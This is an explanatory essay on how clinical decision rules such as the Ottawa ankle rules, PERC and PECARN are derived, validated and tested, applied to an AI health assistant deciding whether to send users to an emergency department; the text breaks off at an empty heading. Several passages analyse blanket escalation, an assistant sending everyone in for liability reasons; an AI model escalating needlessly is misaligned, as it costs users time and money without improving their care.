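Clinicians feel strongly about missed diagnoses. In *Anxiety about anxiety*, a survey of emergency department staff about chest pain, 52% said an acceptable rate of missed acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) was below 1%, and another 44% said 1 to 2%. Most of the Dutch GPs surveyed in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* would accept a miss rate of 0.1 to 1.0%, although the estimated actual rate was 0.5 to 5.0%.

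The formula already allows for misses being worse, because B can be 50 or 100 times C, but C still has to be above zero, because a needless visit has some downside. A low tolerance for missed heart attacks also doesn't carry over to ankles, where a miss usually means a delay. For a red flag, though, B is so large that the argument for escalating everyone fully holds. A foot that has gone pale from lack of blood may be lost without prompt treatment, so the threshold is close to zero and the assistant should send the person in without applying any rule.

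Escalation can also do serious harm, as in testing for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors can use an eight-item rule called PERC to decide which low-risk patients need no tests. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015), in *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, cite a calculation using Pauker and Kassirer's method that testing does more harm than good when the probability of a clot is below 1.8%. In the study that produced PERC, 1.4% of the low-risk patients cleared by the rule had a clot, which is below that threshold.

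Sending everyone for tests isn't automatically the safe choice. Freund and colleagues also cite an estimate that testing 10,000 patients whom PERC had cleared would find 30 clots, but that the tests and treatment would cause 73 serious harms, 36 of them fatal. The ranges are wide (6 to 60 clots and 14 to 140 harms), so testing could do more good than harm.

PERC can meet the 1.8% threshold in one group of patients and fail it in another. Two early European studies, which included people at every level of risk, found clots in 5.4% and 6.7% of the patients PERC cleared. A later study limited to low-risk patients found clots in 0.5% of those cleared.

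*Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* (MDLinx, 2026) quotes an emergency physician on Reddit who wrote that deciding what is an emergency was "never the laymen's job", and that doctors can only do that job if the person comes in. This is a fair objection to using the Ottawa rules at home, where no clinician is there to press on the ankle.

The threshold shows how much accuracy the rule can lose before escalating everyone becomes the better choice. If B is 50 times C and 15% of users have a fracture, the negative likelihood ratio has to stay below about 0.11 when people examine themselves, which is barely worse than the 0.08 that clinicians achieve. If only 5% have a fracture, it can rise to about 0.38. The lack of a clinician's examination is therefore a strong objection to the rule if an assistant's users resemble emergency patients, and a much weaker one if most of them have milder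 injuries. Either way, a builder needs to measure how well people do the checks.

Unreliable answers justify escalating everyone only if they carry almost no information. The assistant can usually tell which answers are doubtful. If someone says they can walk but then mentions hopping to the sofa, it's unclear whether they can walk, and the assistant can ask again. If the answer stays unclear and could change the result, the assistant should escalate that person, but it needn't escalate someone else who has just walked across the kitchen. Blanket escalation also depends on these answers, because the assistant still has to choose between an ambulance, an emergency department and an appointment next week, and has no other information to use.

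### Who gets blamed for a mistake

Someone harmed by false reassurance has an obvious complaint, as in the Florida pastor's lawsuit over GPT-4o, but someone who waits two hours for a normal X-ray has little to sue over. If a company may have to pay for misses but never pays for wasted trips, its own C is close to zero, and so is the threshold it gets from the formula. Blanket escalation then becomes the company's cheapest policy, even if most users would be better off with a rule.

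Doctors face similar pressure. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* describes how medicolegal pressure, especially in the United States, leads doctors to test patients they are convinced have no clot. The American team behind PERC developed the rule partly in response to this.

An ambulance worker quoted by MDLinx wrote that AI companies "get all of the reward and none of the risk" and should pay when their advice causes harm, whether through a needless visit or a missed emergency. That would bring a company's threshold for escalating closer to its users', but needless visits are so common, and each does so little harm, that it is hard to see how anyone would collect compensation.

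A company might escalate everyone for fear of blame, but that doesn't improve the advice for the person with the ankle injury. Bachmann and ter Riet think that agreeing on the threshold publicly would largely solve the problem, because a doctor who followed the rules would be acting on a social consensus, leaving "little place for litigation". They were writing about doctors, and a court may see an AI company differently. A builder can at least record, before any miss happens, who set the threshold, what evidence they used and which misses they expected.

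### What over-escalation costs

The best figures for ankles come from *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), a trial with 2,342 adults at two hospitals. At the hospital that adopted the rules, patients without a fracture spent 116 minutes in the emergency department if they had an X-ray and 80 minutes if they didn't. Their estimated medical costs were $173 with an X-ray and $62 without. Satisfaction with care was similar in the two groups (96% and 95%), and 5% of each group had an X-ray later.

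Applying these figures to the 1,000 invented patients gives a rough estimate of the time and money blanket escalation would take. If all 289 people without a fracture whom the rule clears went in for an X-ray, they would spend about 560 hours in the department, and their care would cost about $50,000 at 1994 prices. Four people would have their fractures found sooner, at about 140 hours and $12,500 each. Travel and lost pay would add to the cost. Some people would think the earlier diagnoses worth this substantial amount of time and money.

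Radiation hardly matters for an ankle, because an ankle X-ray gives a tiny dose compared with a chest CT scan. In testing for lung clots, radiation is a real but small part of the harm. Freund and colleagues cite an estimate that, per 10,000 people tested, radiation causes 5 cancers, the scan dye causes 50 cases of kidney failure, and blood thinners cause 17 severe bleeds. *Application of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC rule) and age-adjusted D-Dimer* also cites a figure of 24% for incidental findings on scans, such as lung nodules, which bring anxiety and further costs.

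#### Crowding

People with minor problems appear to delay sicker emergency patients only slightly. *The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* (2007) analysed 4.1 million visits to 110 emergency departments in Ontario. For every ten extra patients with minor problems who arrived in an eight-hour period, sicker patients stayed 5.4 minutes longer and waited 2.1 minutes longer to see a doctor, an effect the researchers called negligible.

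Squires, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *What impact would reducing low-acuity attendance have*, found a much larger effect in a computer simulation of one big British hospital. When they removed all the low-acuity patients, a fifth of the total, the average stay for everyone else fell from 239 to 185 minutes. Removing a third of them achieved more than half of that improvement. In the simulation, queues build up quickly once staff and cubicles are all busy, which may explain the difference from Ontario. But four clinicians estimated most of the timings. The study also counted patients as low-acuity only if they had no investigations beyond a urine test, so someone who had an ankle X-ray wouldn't be removed.

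Reviews from 2026 mostly attribute emergency department crowding to causes other than minor visits. Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality*, describe boarding as a major cause. Boarding means that admitted patients wait in the emergency department for a hospital bed, which someone with a sprained ankle doesn't need. *Factors Influencing Non-urgent Emergency Department Visits* treats minor visits as one contributing factor among several.

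Long waits in emergency departments are associated with deaths. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* reports one extra death for every 82 admitted patients whose move to a bed is delayed beyond six to eight hours. In *Association between waiting times and short term mortality and hospital admission* (2011), Guttmann and colleagues studied patients who went home from Ontario emergency departments. Among the more urgent cases, the odds of dying soon afterwards were 1.79 times as high for patients who came during shifts when the average stay was at least six hours as for those who came when it was under one hour. Both studies are observational, so it would be wrong to blame a share of these deaths on unnecessary ankle visits. Altamura and colleagues also conclude that their own pooled data do not establish that boarding causes deaths.

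Crowding increases the burden on the person sent in. *Effect of crowding on length of stay for common chief complaints* found that low-acuity patients with a painful or swollen limb stayed 103 minutes when the department was quiet and 232 minutes when it was crowded. C is therefore higher on a busy Saturday night, and an assistant might reasonably suggest that someone with a possible fracture and no red flags wait until the next morning to go in.

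#### Ignoring warnings

It's plausible that people will stop listening to an assistant that tells them to see a doctor about everything, even when the advice matters. The usual evidence for this is that clinicians dismiss many of the pop-up alerts in prescribing software. But clinicians see those alerts all day and are trained to judge them, while a patient might ask an assistant about only a few symptoms a year. Override rates from hospitals therefore can't be used to predict what patients will do.

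The anecdotes about patients instead suggest too much trust in AI. Doctors quoted by MDLinx complain about people who trust the chatbot too much and argue when an examination finds nothing wrong. The ambulance worker describes patients who hadn't thought they had an emergency until an AI frightened them. These are Reddit comments, so they can't show how common either reaction is. A builder who wants to count lost trust as a harm of blanket escalation would have to follow users over time and check whether those who received needless warnings were less likely to act on a justified one.

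### Choosing a policy for a complaint

For people without red flags, a builder can choose between the two policies by asking four questions about the complaint:

1. Is there a validated rule for it? If there isn't, the builder can use a triage protocol. Escalating everyone makes sense only if the risk among people without red flags is above the threshold, which it isn't for a common cold.
2. Can people supply the findings? If most can't, the rule will rarely clear anyone and the assistant may as well escalate from the start. If only a few can't, it should escalate those few.
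3. Would a missed case give enough warning for safety-netting to work? If people can deteriorate suddenly, B is much larger and the threshold much lower.
4. Is the risk after a negative result below the threshold, even at the upper end of its range?

The answer to the third question is favorable for ankle injuries, since a missed fracture usually keeps hurting and the person can still go in. The answer to the first is only a partial yes, because researchers validated the Ottawa rules for clinicians deciding on X-rays. The answer to the fourth depends on who uses the assistant. If 15% of users have a fracture, the upper end of the range is 3.1%, which is above a 2% threshold. If 5% do, the upper end is about 0.9%, which is low enough even for someone who thinks a missed fracture is as bad as 100 wasted trips. That calculation assumes that people can press the right bones as well as a clinician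 can, so a builder needs to find out how many users have fractures and how well they examine themselves.

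## How a decision rule is derived from patient data

To derive a decision rule, researchers record many findings in a large group of patients, determine which patients have the condition, and look for a short list of findings that identifies all or nearly all of those who do. A shortcut at any stage can produce a rule that catches every case in the published study but misses cases in later patients. Developers of AI assistants should therefore read the derivation study as well as the rule.

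The Ottawa ankle rules started as Ian Stiell's master's thesis, *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the emergency department use*. Stiell recalls in CIHR's *Dr. Ian Stiell’s emergency department rulebook* that when he was a young emergency doctor, "we didn't really assess patients. We just ordered the x-rays." His group first checked how doctors were using X-rays. Tsui, Kong and Tsang report in *Ottawa Ankle Rules for assessment of ankle injuries* (2011) that experienced emergency physicians could already tell fractures from other injuries accurately but were reluctant to act on their judgment. A rule could give them a reason to trust an examination that found no sign of a fracture.

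The derivation took five months at two university hospitals. After a pilot with 155 adults, the researchers enrolled 750 more. Of these, 689 had ankle X-rays and 230 had foot X-rays, and some had both. The ankle X-rays showed 70 significant fractures of the malleoli, and the foot X-rays showed 32 significant fractures of the midfoot.

### Defining the outcome

The Ottawa group excluded some small fractures from those its rule had to detect. When an ankle twists, a ligament can pull off a flake of bone, an injury doctors call an avulsion. According to the emergency medicine site Core EM, the study counted an avulsion only if it was larger than 3 mm, because doctors at the study hospitals used a plaster splint for flakes above roughly that size. Finding a smaller flake would not have changed the treatment, and a rule that had to detect every flake would probably have sent more people for X-rays.

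Researchers should choose such a definition before they see the results. Otherwise they could dismiss a fracture the rule missed as too small to matter. *Derivation of clinical prediction rules to identify children with fractures* (2004), a later study of twisted ankles in children, set the same 3 mm limit in advance.

The definition leaves out several injuries that a patient might care about, so someone the rule clears may still have a small avulsion, a torn ligament or a fracture that an X-ray doesn't show. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical Value of the Ottawa Ankle Rules for Diagnosis of Fractures*, looked for hidden fractures only in patients whose examination strongly suggested a break but whose X-rays were clean, which cannot show how many occur in people with a negative examination. An assistant that tells someone "your ankle isn't broken" is therefore claiming more than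 the study measured, and "you're unlikely to have a break that needs a cast" would be more accurate.

A much larger study faced the same choice with children's head injuries. PECARN, a research network of American children's emergency departments, wanted to know which children could safely go without a CT scan, which exposes the brain to radiation. It enrolled children in 25 departments within 24 hours of a minor head injury. PECARN's *Documentation and Data Dictionary for the Public Use Dataset* (2012) lists the four events that made an injury "clinically important":

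- death from the brain injury
- brain surgery
- a breathing tube for more than 24 hours because of the injury
- two or more nights in hospital because of the injury, with damage visible on CT

Children did not count as having the outcome if they stayed one night because of a minor CT finding, if doctors kept them in hospital for social reasons, or if they had a concussion with a normal scan, however long the headaches lasted.

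The researchers could establish this outcome without scanning every child. Between 7 and 90 days after the visit, they telephoned the parents or guardians of children who had gone home. If they couldn't reach anyone, they searched medical records, the department's quality records and the county morgue's records. A small bleed that healed unnoticed in an unscanned child would not appear in the data, but the study was not designed to detect such bleeds.

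Deciding which injuries are "important" still involves judgement in both studies. How long a child stays in hospital depends partly on how cautious the doctors are, and the 3 mm limit depended on when two Canadian hospitals used plaster. *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries* (Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues, 2009) reports 376 important injuries among 42,412 children, or 0.9%. Only 60 children had brain surgery, so most of the 376 met the definition in some other way.

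### Recording findings before the result is known

Researchers next list every finding that might help, usually drawing on earlier studies and on what doctors already look for. Earlier studies of ankle injuries contradicted each other. Tsui and colleagues describe two that treated swelling as a necessary sign of fracture and another in which 11% of malleolar fractures had no swelling. The Ottawa group chose 32 candidate findings and had doctors record all of them on a standard form.

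The doctors filled in the form before the X-ray. A doctor who has already seen a crack in the bone is likely to press harder on that spot and record it as tender, which would make tenderness look like a better predictor than it is. Similarly, a radiologist who knows where it hurts may look harder there. In the Ottawa study, the radiologist read the X-rays without knowing what the doctors had found.

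Many researchers skip these precautions, or at least don't report them. In *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage*, Hess, Wells and colleagues (2008) reviewed earlier prediction rules for chest pain before planning their own. Fourteen studies reported using a standard form, but only four explicitly reported that doctors recorded the findings without knowing the outcome.

The form also needs an answer for cases where the doctor can't tell. On PECARN's form, doctors recorded whether they could feel a skull fracture, and they could choose "unclear exam" if, for example, there was heavy swelling. The researchers grouped "unclear" with "yes" when they built the rule, so a developer who codes an unclear skull examination as "no" would be applying a different rule from the one PECARN derived.

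### Measuring agreement between examiners

A finding is of little use if two doctors who examine the same ankle disagree about it. In the Ottawa study, a second doctor also examined patients, and the researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

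Suppose two doctors press the outer malleolus of the same 100 patients. Both find it tender in 30, both find it not tender in 50, and they disagree about 20, with each calling 10 of those tender. They agree 80% of the time. Each doctor calls 40% of the ankles tender, so by chance alone they would both say "tender" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both say "not tender" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), for a total of 52% agreement. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

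Those doctors agreed too little to meet the Ottawa group's standard. According to Core EM, the group kept a finding only if its kappa was at least 0.6, so a finding strongly associated with fractures could still be dropped because doctors disagreed too often about whether it was present. Hess and colleagues found only one earlier chest pain study that had checked agreement, and it didn't report kappa for the findings it considered.

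The kappa values in a derivation study measure agreement between two trained doctors. They are a best case for an AI assistant, which relies on what users find when they examine themselves, for example by pressing on an injured ankle.

### Selecting the findings

The researchers then choose which of the remaining findings to include in the rule. The Ottawa group first tested each finding separately for an association with fractures, then analysed the findings together.

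Researchers need to test the findings together because they overlap. People with a tender malleolus are also more likely to have trouble walking, so testing either finding alone attributes some of the other's predictive value to it. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, warn against simply adding up risk factors that were tested one at a time, because such scores are much less accurate. They also advise against dropping a candidate finding just because it isn't statistically significant on its own.

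The Ottawa group tried the two common methods for analysing findings together and built its rules with recursive partitioning, which repeatedly splits the patients into smaller groups. The software starts with everyone who had an ankle X-ray and picks the finding that best separates the fractures from the rest. If that finding is tenderness of the outer malleolus, everyone who has it goes into the X-ray group. The software then picks the finding that best identifies the fractures among the remaining patients, and repeats this step until the group left over has no fractures, or too few to split further. The result can be a list in which any one item is enough to require an X-ray, which is easy to remember in a busy department.

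Logistic regression gives each finding a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. Cowley and colleagues give the example of a rule for nausea after surgery. Being female has a weight of 1.27, which multiplies the odds of nausea by about 3.6, and a history of nausea after surgery or motion sickness has a weight of 0.65, which multiplies them by about 1.9. Doctors find such formulas awkward to use at the bedside, but software can calculate them easily. A probability lets an assistant apply whatever threshold its clinicians or its user have chosen, whereas the Ottawa rules have a single cut-off built in.

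### Setting the cut-off

The Ottawa group set that cut-off so that the rules missed no significant fractures. Core EM adds that, for the ankle, the group chose the version with the fewest findings. In *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography*, an ankle X-ray was necessary for someone with pain near the malleoli who also had at least one of these:

- age 55 or over
- bone tenderness at the tip or back edge of either malleolus
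- inability to bear weight both immediately after the injury and in the emergency department

The foot rule required pain in the midfoot and tenderness at the base of the fifth metatarsal, the navicular or the cuboid (a bone on the outer side of the midfoot). The table shows how the two rules performed in the patients whose data the group used to derive them. The numbers of people cleared are calculated from the published percentages.

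| | Ankle rule | Foot rule |
|---|---|---|
| People X-rayed | 689 | 230 |
| Significant fractures | 70 | 32 |
| Fractures missed | 0 | 0 |
| People cleared | 248 | 49 |
| Specificity | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| X-rays avoided | 36.0% | 21.3% |

Doctors now use a slightly revised version of these rules. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) describes how the group tested the original rules on 1,032 more patients and refined them. The group dropped age and the cuboid, because the rules still caught every significant fracture without them, and added the walking test to the foot rule. As a result, the 65-year-old woman with osteoporosis who limps but has no bone tenderness doesn't need an X-ray under the current rules, though she would have needed one under the 1992 version because of her age.

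Aiming to miss no fractures means accepting any number of needless X-rays to find one more. Few people would agree to that if asked directly. If the last finding added to a rule catches one more fracture but sends 80 more people for needless X-rays, it is worth including only to someone who thinks a missed fracture is at least 80 times as bad as a needless X-ray. Derivation papers could help by reporting how many extra fractures and X-rays each finding adds, and those numbers are worth looking for.

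A child can test positive on the head injury rules and still have a low risk of an important injury. Altered mental status, such as drowsiness, agitation or slow responses, is enough by itself to make the rule positive. But PECARN found that of the 1,245 children with altered mental status and no other risk factor in the rule, only 17 (1.4%) had an important injury and none needed brain surgery. PECARN now suggests that doctors talk to parents about watching such a child in the department as an alternative to a CT scan. The risk was 3.5% in children who had both a slightly reduced score on a standard coma scale and another sign of confusion.

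### Overfitting

A rule fits the patients it came from better than it will fit other patients. Some of the patterns in any set of patients are accidental, and a method that searches for patterns will pick up some of these along with the real ones, which statisticians call overfitting.

Near the end of recursive partitioning, a useless finding can enter the rule by chance. Suppose the first few findings catch all but three of the fractures, and the software is searching for one more finding to catch those three. A useless finding that half of all patients have, such as an injury to the left ankle rather than the right, has a 1 in 8 chance of being present in all three patients. With 20 such findings to choose from, the chance that at least one fits all three patients is about 93%. The researchers could add that finding and report 100% sensitivity, but in new patients it would catch only half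 of the fractures that the other findings miss.

Age cut-offs are especially prone to overfitting, because researchers can try 50, 55 and 60 and keep whichever works best in their data. Cowley and colleagues advise against cutting a continuous measurement into categories at all. The Ottawa papers don't show that overfitting explains the original age item, but the rules lost no sensitivity without that item.

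The main protection is to study enough people with the condition. Cowley and colleagues recommend at least ten outcome events, here fractures, for each candidate predictor. The count includes every candidate the researchers tried, even those left out of the final rule. For 32 candidates, that means 320 fractures. The Ottawa study had 70 ankle fractures, about two per candidate, and 32 foot fractures, or one per candidate. The researchers dropped some candidates for poor agreement before the final analysis, so the true ratios are somewhat better, but the study was still small by this standard. It helps that the study's predictors make anatomical sense, since pressing on a broken bone would be expected to hurt.

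The total number of patients can be misleading. PECARN enrolled more than 50 times as many patients as the Ottawa study but had fewer than four times as many outcome events (376 versus 102), because important brain injuries are rare. It also derived separate rules for children under two and for older children, so each rule was based on only some of those events. PECARN used 33,785 of the children to derive the rules and the other 8,627 to test them.

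Researchers can also estimate how much overfitting inflates a rule's accuracy without recruiting new patients. In cross-validation, they might split the patients into ten parts, derive a rule from nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The 2004 study of children's ankles used a version of this method. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the same patients, derive a rule from each, and measure how much worse it performs on the full group. Cowley and colleagues stress that researchers must repeat every step of the derivation each time, including the choice of findings. If they choose the findings first, using all the patients, they will miss much of the overfitting.

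Neither technique shows how the rule will work with other doctors in another hospital. Cowley and colleagues therefore say nobody should use a rule in practice based on its derivation alone, except perhaps one meant for a single setting.

### What "100% sensitivity" means

Even without overfitting, a rule may miss no fractures in a study just by chance. If a rule really misses 3% of fractures, it has a 97% chance of catching any one fracture and a 0.97^100, or about 5%, chance of catching 100 in a row. By convention, researchers rule out a miss rate only if it would produce no misses less than 5% of the time. So a study with 100 fractures and no misses can't rule out a true miss rate of about 3%.

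| Fractures in the study, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 32 (Ottawa foot rule) | 8.9% |
| 70 (Ottawa ankle rule) | 4.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of fractures gives nearly the same answer. Published confidence intervals usually leave 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end, so they are a little wider. For 70 fractures, the upper limit of such an interval would be 5.1%.

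These limits are too favorable to the rules for a derivation study. The calculation assumes that the researchers fixed the rule before they counted its misses, but the Ottawa group chose its rules because they missed nothing in these patients. The absence of misses is therefore weak evidence of how the rules will perform elsewhere. Tsui and colleagues report that the original foot rule missed one of 49 significant fractures among the next 1,032 patients.

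The same calculation can be applied to the people the ankle rule cleared. None of those 248 people had a significant fracture, so the upper limit on the risk for a person with a negative result is 3 divided by 248, or about 1.2%. The earlier figure of 4.2% is the upper limit on the share of fractures the rule misses. Papers and product pages sometimes quote only the figure that makes the rule look better.

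Reporting a rule's sensitivity matters most when the condition is rare. In the PECARN study, 0.9% of the children had an important injury, so a rule that cleared half of them by coin toss would be right for 99.1% of those it cleared but would miss half of the injuries. A claim that "99% of people we told to stay home were fine" therefore can't be judged without the sensitivity and the number of cases behind it.

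### A checklist for reading a derivation study

Most of these questions come from the standards that Hess and colleagues and Cowley and colleagues set out.

1. Did the researchers define the outcome before they saw the results, and does it include the harms that the assistant's users need to avoid?
2. Did doctors examine the patients for the study and fill in a standard form, or did someone extract the findings from old records?
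3. Did they record the findings before anyone knew the outcome, and did the person who judged the outcome not know the findings?
4. How did the researchers find out what happened to patients who had no scan or X-ray?
5. Did two examiners assess the same patients, and is kappa at least 0.6 for every finding in the rule?
6. How many people had the condition for each candidate finding? Fewer than ten is a reason for caution.
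7. Does the paper name the method that selected the findings and explain how the researchers chose the cut-off?
8. Did they use cross-validation or bootstrapping, and repeat every step, including the selection of findings?
9. If the rule missed nobody, what is 3 divided by the number of people with the condition?
10. Were the patients similar to the people who will use the assistant?
11. Did the researchers change the rule afterwards? A developer who copied the 1992 ankle paper would get the age item that Stiell's group removed a year later.

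## How a rule is validated and shown to change care

Even if a rule catches every fracture in the patients it came from, researchers still have to validate it on new patients and then run an impact study to find out whether using it improves care. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007), in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*, write that most rules never come into use because nobody tests them adequately at these stages. They say a rule may do worse in new patients because of overfitting, a different prevalence of the condition, or differences in how people apply the rule.

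### Levels of evidence

Validation studies differ in how closely they resemble the study that derived the rule. Ban, Emparanza and colleagues (2016), in *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation*, call a validation narrow if the settings, patients or clinicians are similar to the original ones, and broad if all three are different. Cross-validation and bootstrapping reuse the original patients' data, so a rule tested only by these methods still counts as derived but not validated.

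| Evidence so far | What a builder can do with the rule |
|---|---|
| Derivation only | Borrow its findings as questions to ask, but not use it to clear anyone |
| Narrow validation | Apply it cautiously to people who closely resemble the study's patients |
| Broad validation | Rely on its accuracy across the range of patients, settings and examiners tested |
| Impact study | Expect it to change care, if people use it as they did in the study |

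A rule can be accurate and still not change care if doctors ignore it or were already testing only the people it flags.

### How study design inflates accuracy

Ban's team collected 287 validation studies from 15 systematic reviews and checked whether studies with weaker designs reported higher accuracy. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. A useless rule has a ratio of 1. In the table of 1,000 invented ankle patients, the ratio is 146/4 divided by 561/289, or about 19.

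Three flaws went with inflated ratios:

- In a case-control design, researchers apply the rule after they have determined who has the condition. The ratio was 2.2 times as high in these studies.
- With differential verification, researchers check some patients with one test and the rest with another, for example by X-raying some and telephoning the others. This doubled the ratio.
- Samples with fewer than 100 people who had the condition, or fewer than 100 who didn't, raised it 1.9 times. Some 87% of the studies were this small.

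If the ratio of 19 came from a case-control study with typical inflation, the true value would be about 8.5. With the same specificity, sensitivity would be 94% instead of 97%, and the rule would miss eight or nine of the 150 fractures instead of four. The risk of fracture after a negative result would be about 2.9% instead of 1.4%, which would change the advice for someone with a 2% threshold.

These multipliers are rough. The confidence interval for case-control designs runs from 1.2 to 4.3. More worryingly, when other reviewers reclassified a sample of the same studies, they agreed with the original classifications of case-control design and verification hardly more often than chance would predict (kappa was 0.05 and zero, compared with 0.64 for sample size). Ban and colleagues blame this largely on vague descriptions in the papers. Earlier research on diagnostic tests had found the same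 two biases, so they are probably real.

The study could not show that narrow validation makes a rule look better than it is. The ratio was 1.8 times as high in narrow validations, with an interval from 0.8 to 4.4, but only 1.3 times as high without one outlying analysis. Many of the reviews contained only one type of validation, so there was little to compare. A builder should still prefer broad validation, since an assistant's users will differ from any hospital's patients.

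Only 7% of the studies described how they made sure people applied the rule correctly, for instance through training. An assistant needs this information when it has to explain to someone how to press on a bone.

### The accuracy of the ankle rules

Doctors have broadly validated the Ottawa ankle rules. Bachmann and colleagues pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients, and the rules missed a fracture in 47 of them. That is 0.3% of all patients, whereas a miss rate would be the share of fractures missed. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 96.4% in studies that tested the ankle and foot rules together to 99.6% in studies of patients seen within 48 hours. Studies with sounder designs had slightly worse negative likelihood ratios, as one would expect from Ban's results.

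The likelihood ratio was also worse in studies where fractures were more common. Bachmann's team calculated the risk of fracture after a negative result, assuming a 15% prevalence in every group. The risk was 0.7% using results from the studies with the lowest fracture prevalence and 3.7% using results from those with the highest, which correspond to likelihood ratios of about 0.04 and 0.22. This is encouraging for an assistant whose users mostly have mild injuries, because they would start with a lower risk and a negative result might also reduce it by a larger factor. However, clinicians examined the patients in the low-prevalence studies too.

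Specificity varied much more, from 10% to 79% in individual studies, so it is hard to predict how many X-rays the rules will save in a new place. Bachmann's team suspected that the variation came from differences in examiners' skill, how they pressed, and how readily patients express pain. People who examine themselves probably vary at least as much.

#### A worse result in 2022

A later meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, looks much less favorable. It pooled 15 studies of 8,560 adults and found a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 25% and a negative likelihood ratio of 0.15. (The abstract swaps the positive and negative likelihood ratios.) At that sensitivity, the rule would miss about 13 of 150 fractures instead of four.

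Three studies account for 116 of the 130 missed fractures. In one, the researchers used a modified rule and also counted foot fractures. *Adequacy of clinical information in X-ray referrals for traumatic ankle injury* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2020) was an audit of X-ray referrals, which may have left out findings the doctor had noticed. The third took place in a military clinic, where soldiers may describe their symptoms differently.

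Excluding studies because of their bad results would be misleading, but there are independent reasons to exclude the first two. One didn't test the Ottawa rules, and the other tested paperwork. Without them, the rules detected 991 of 1,008 fractures, or 98.3%. The military clinic belongs in the total, even though it had only ten fractures, because it used the rules on patients.

The audit is still a useful warning that even a good rule misses fractures when unknown findings are treated as absent. If a referral doesn't mention tenderness, nobody can tell whether the bone was painless or the doctor just didn't write it down. A finding is also unknown if nobody has asked about it or the person can't judge it.

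A rule's sensitivity can depend on how missing test results are handled. In a validation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which is used to decide who needs imaging after a neck injury, doctors did not test how far the patient could turn their neck in 845 of 8,283 cases. The published sensitivity of 99.4% excludes those patients. Seven of them had an important injury, so software that treated an untested neck as normal would have found 161 of 169 important injuries, or 95.3%.

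### The San Francisco Syncope Rule

Some rules do much worse in new patients. The San Francisco Syncope Rule is for people who have fainted, and it is meant to identify those at risk of a serious event such as a dangerous heart rhythm, a stroke or death. According to the *Updated Geriatric Cardiology Guidelines of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* (2019), a patient is at high risk with any one of these:

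- a history of heart failure
- a hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) below 30%
- an abnormal ECG
- shortness of breath
- a systolic blood pressure below 90 on arrival

*Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023) reports that the rule's sensitivity was 96 to 98% in the derivation study and the first validation, which the same team ran. Sensitivity was about 90% in three outside validations and 74% in a fourth. A drop from 98% to 74% means that the rule misses 26 of every 100 people who will have a serious event, instead of 2.

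One likely reason is the ECG item. *Risk stratification of adult emergency department syncope patients* reports that every published study of fainting defined "abnormal ECG" differently and that none of the definitions was based on evidence. Two hospitals could therefore apply the rule faithfully and still flag different people.

The choice of patients also made the rule look better than it was. The original study, like those for other fainting rules, included patients whose serious problem had already become obvious in the emergency department. Flagging these patients counted in the rule's favor, even though doctors don't need a rule to decide whether to keep them in the hospital. In one of the outside validations, sensitivity fell from 89% to 69% when these patients were excluded.

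The same thing could happen with ankles, because an assistant that checks for red flags first will send in anyone with a crooked ankle without applying the rule. If a validation study included many such ankles, the remaining fractures will be less obvious than those in the study, and the rule's sensitivity may be lower than the published figure.

*A Narrative Review of Syncope Decision Rules* adds that rules for fainting depend heavily on medical history, which patients often can't give accurately; some, for example, have undiagnosed heart disease. An assistant would have the same problem and would also lack an ECG or blood test.

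### Whether rules change care

*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules*, the first test of the rules' impact, compared a hospital that adopted them with one that didn't. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the first and rose by 2% at the second. The rules caught all 74 malleolar fractures and all 19 midfoot fractures, and X-ray use did not rise again during the following year. But the researchers had not assigned the hospitals at random, and as Morgenstern points out, the one that adopted the rules was where Stiell's group had developed them.

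The eight-hospital trial tested the rules more widely. More than 200 doctors heard a one-hour lecture and received pocket cards. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, and it fell at every hospital. Stiell and colleagues later telephoned patients who had gone home without a diagnosed fracture. Seven of 1,301 who had not been X-rayed turned out to have a fracture (0.5%), as did three of 732 who had been X-rayed (0.4%). Doctors had applied the rules correctly to only one of the seven. All ten patients healed without lasting effects.

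The trial had no figures on missed fractures from the year before, so it can't show directly that misses didn't increase. The time savings are also uncertain. Patients without a fracture spent 54 minutes in the department if they had no X-ray and 87 if they had one, but this compares different patients in the same year, and those sent for X-rays may have had worse injuries that took longer to treat anyway. *Implementation of the Ottawa Knee Rule for the Use of Radiography* (1997) reported a similar gap for the group's knee rule, 86 minutes against 119.

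Teaching the rules doesn't always change care. Morgenstern cites a study of ten other hospitals where staff attended training and X-ray use went from 73% to 78%, a change that could be chance. X-ray use fell from 75% to 65% at five comparison hospitals, which were already putting the rules into practice on their own. The training probably failed to change doctors' habits, so the result is weak evidence about the rules themselves. Software can apply a rule every time, so an assistant avoids this problem, although its users may still ignore the advice.

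#### Two trials in the same hospitals

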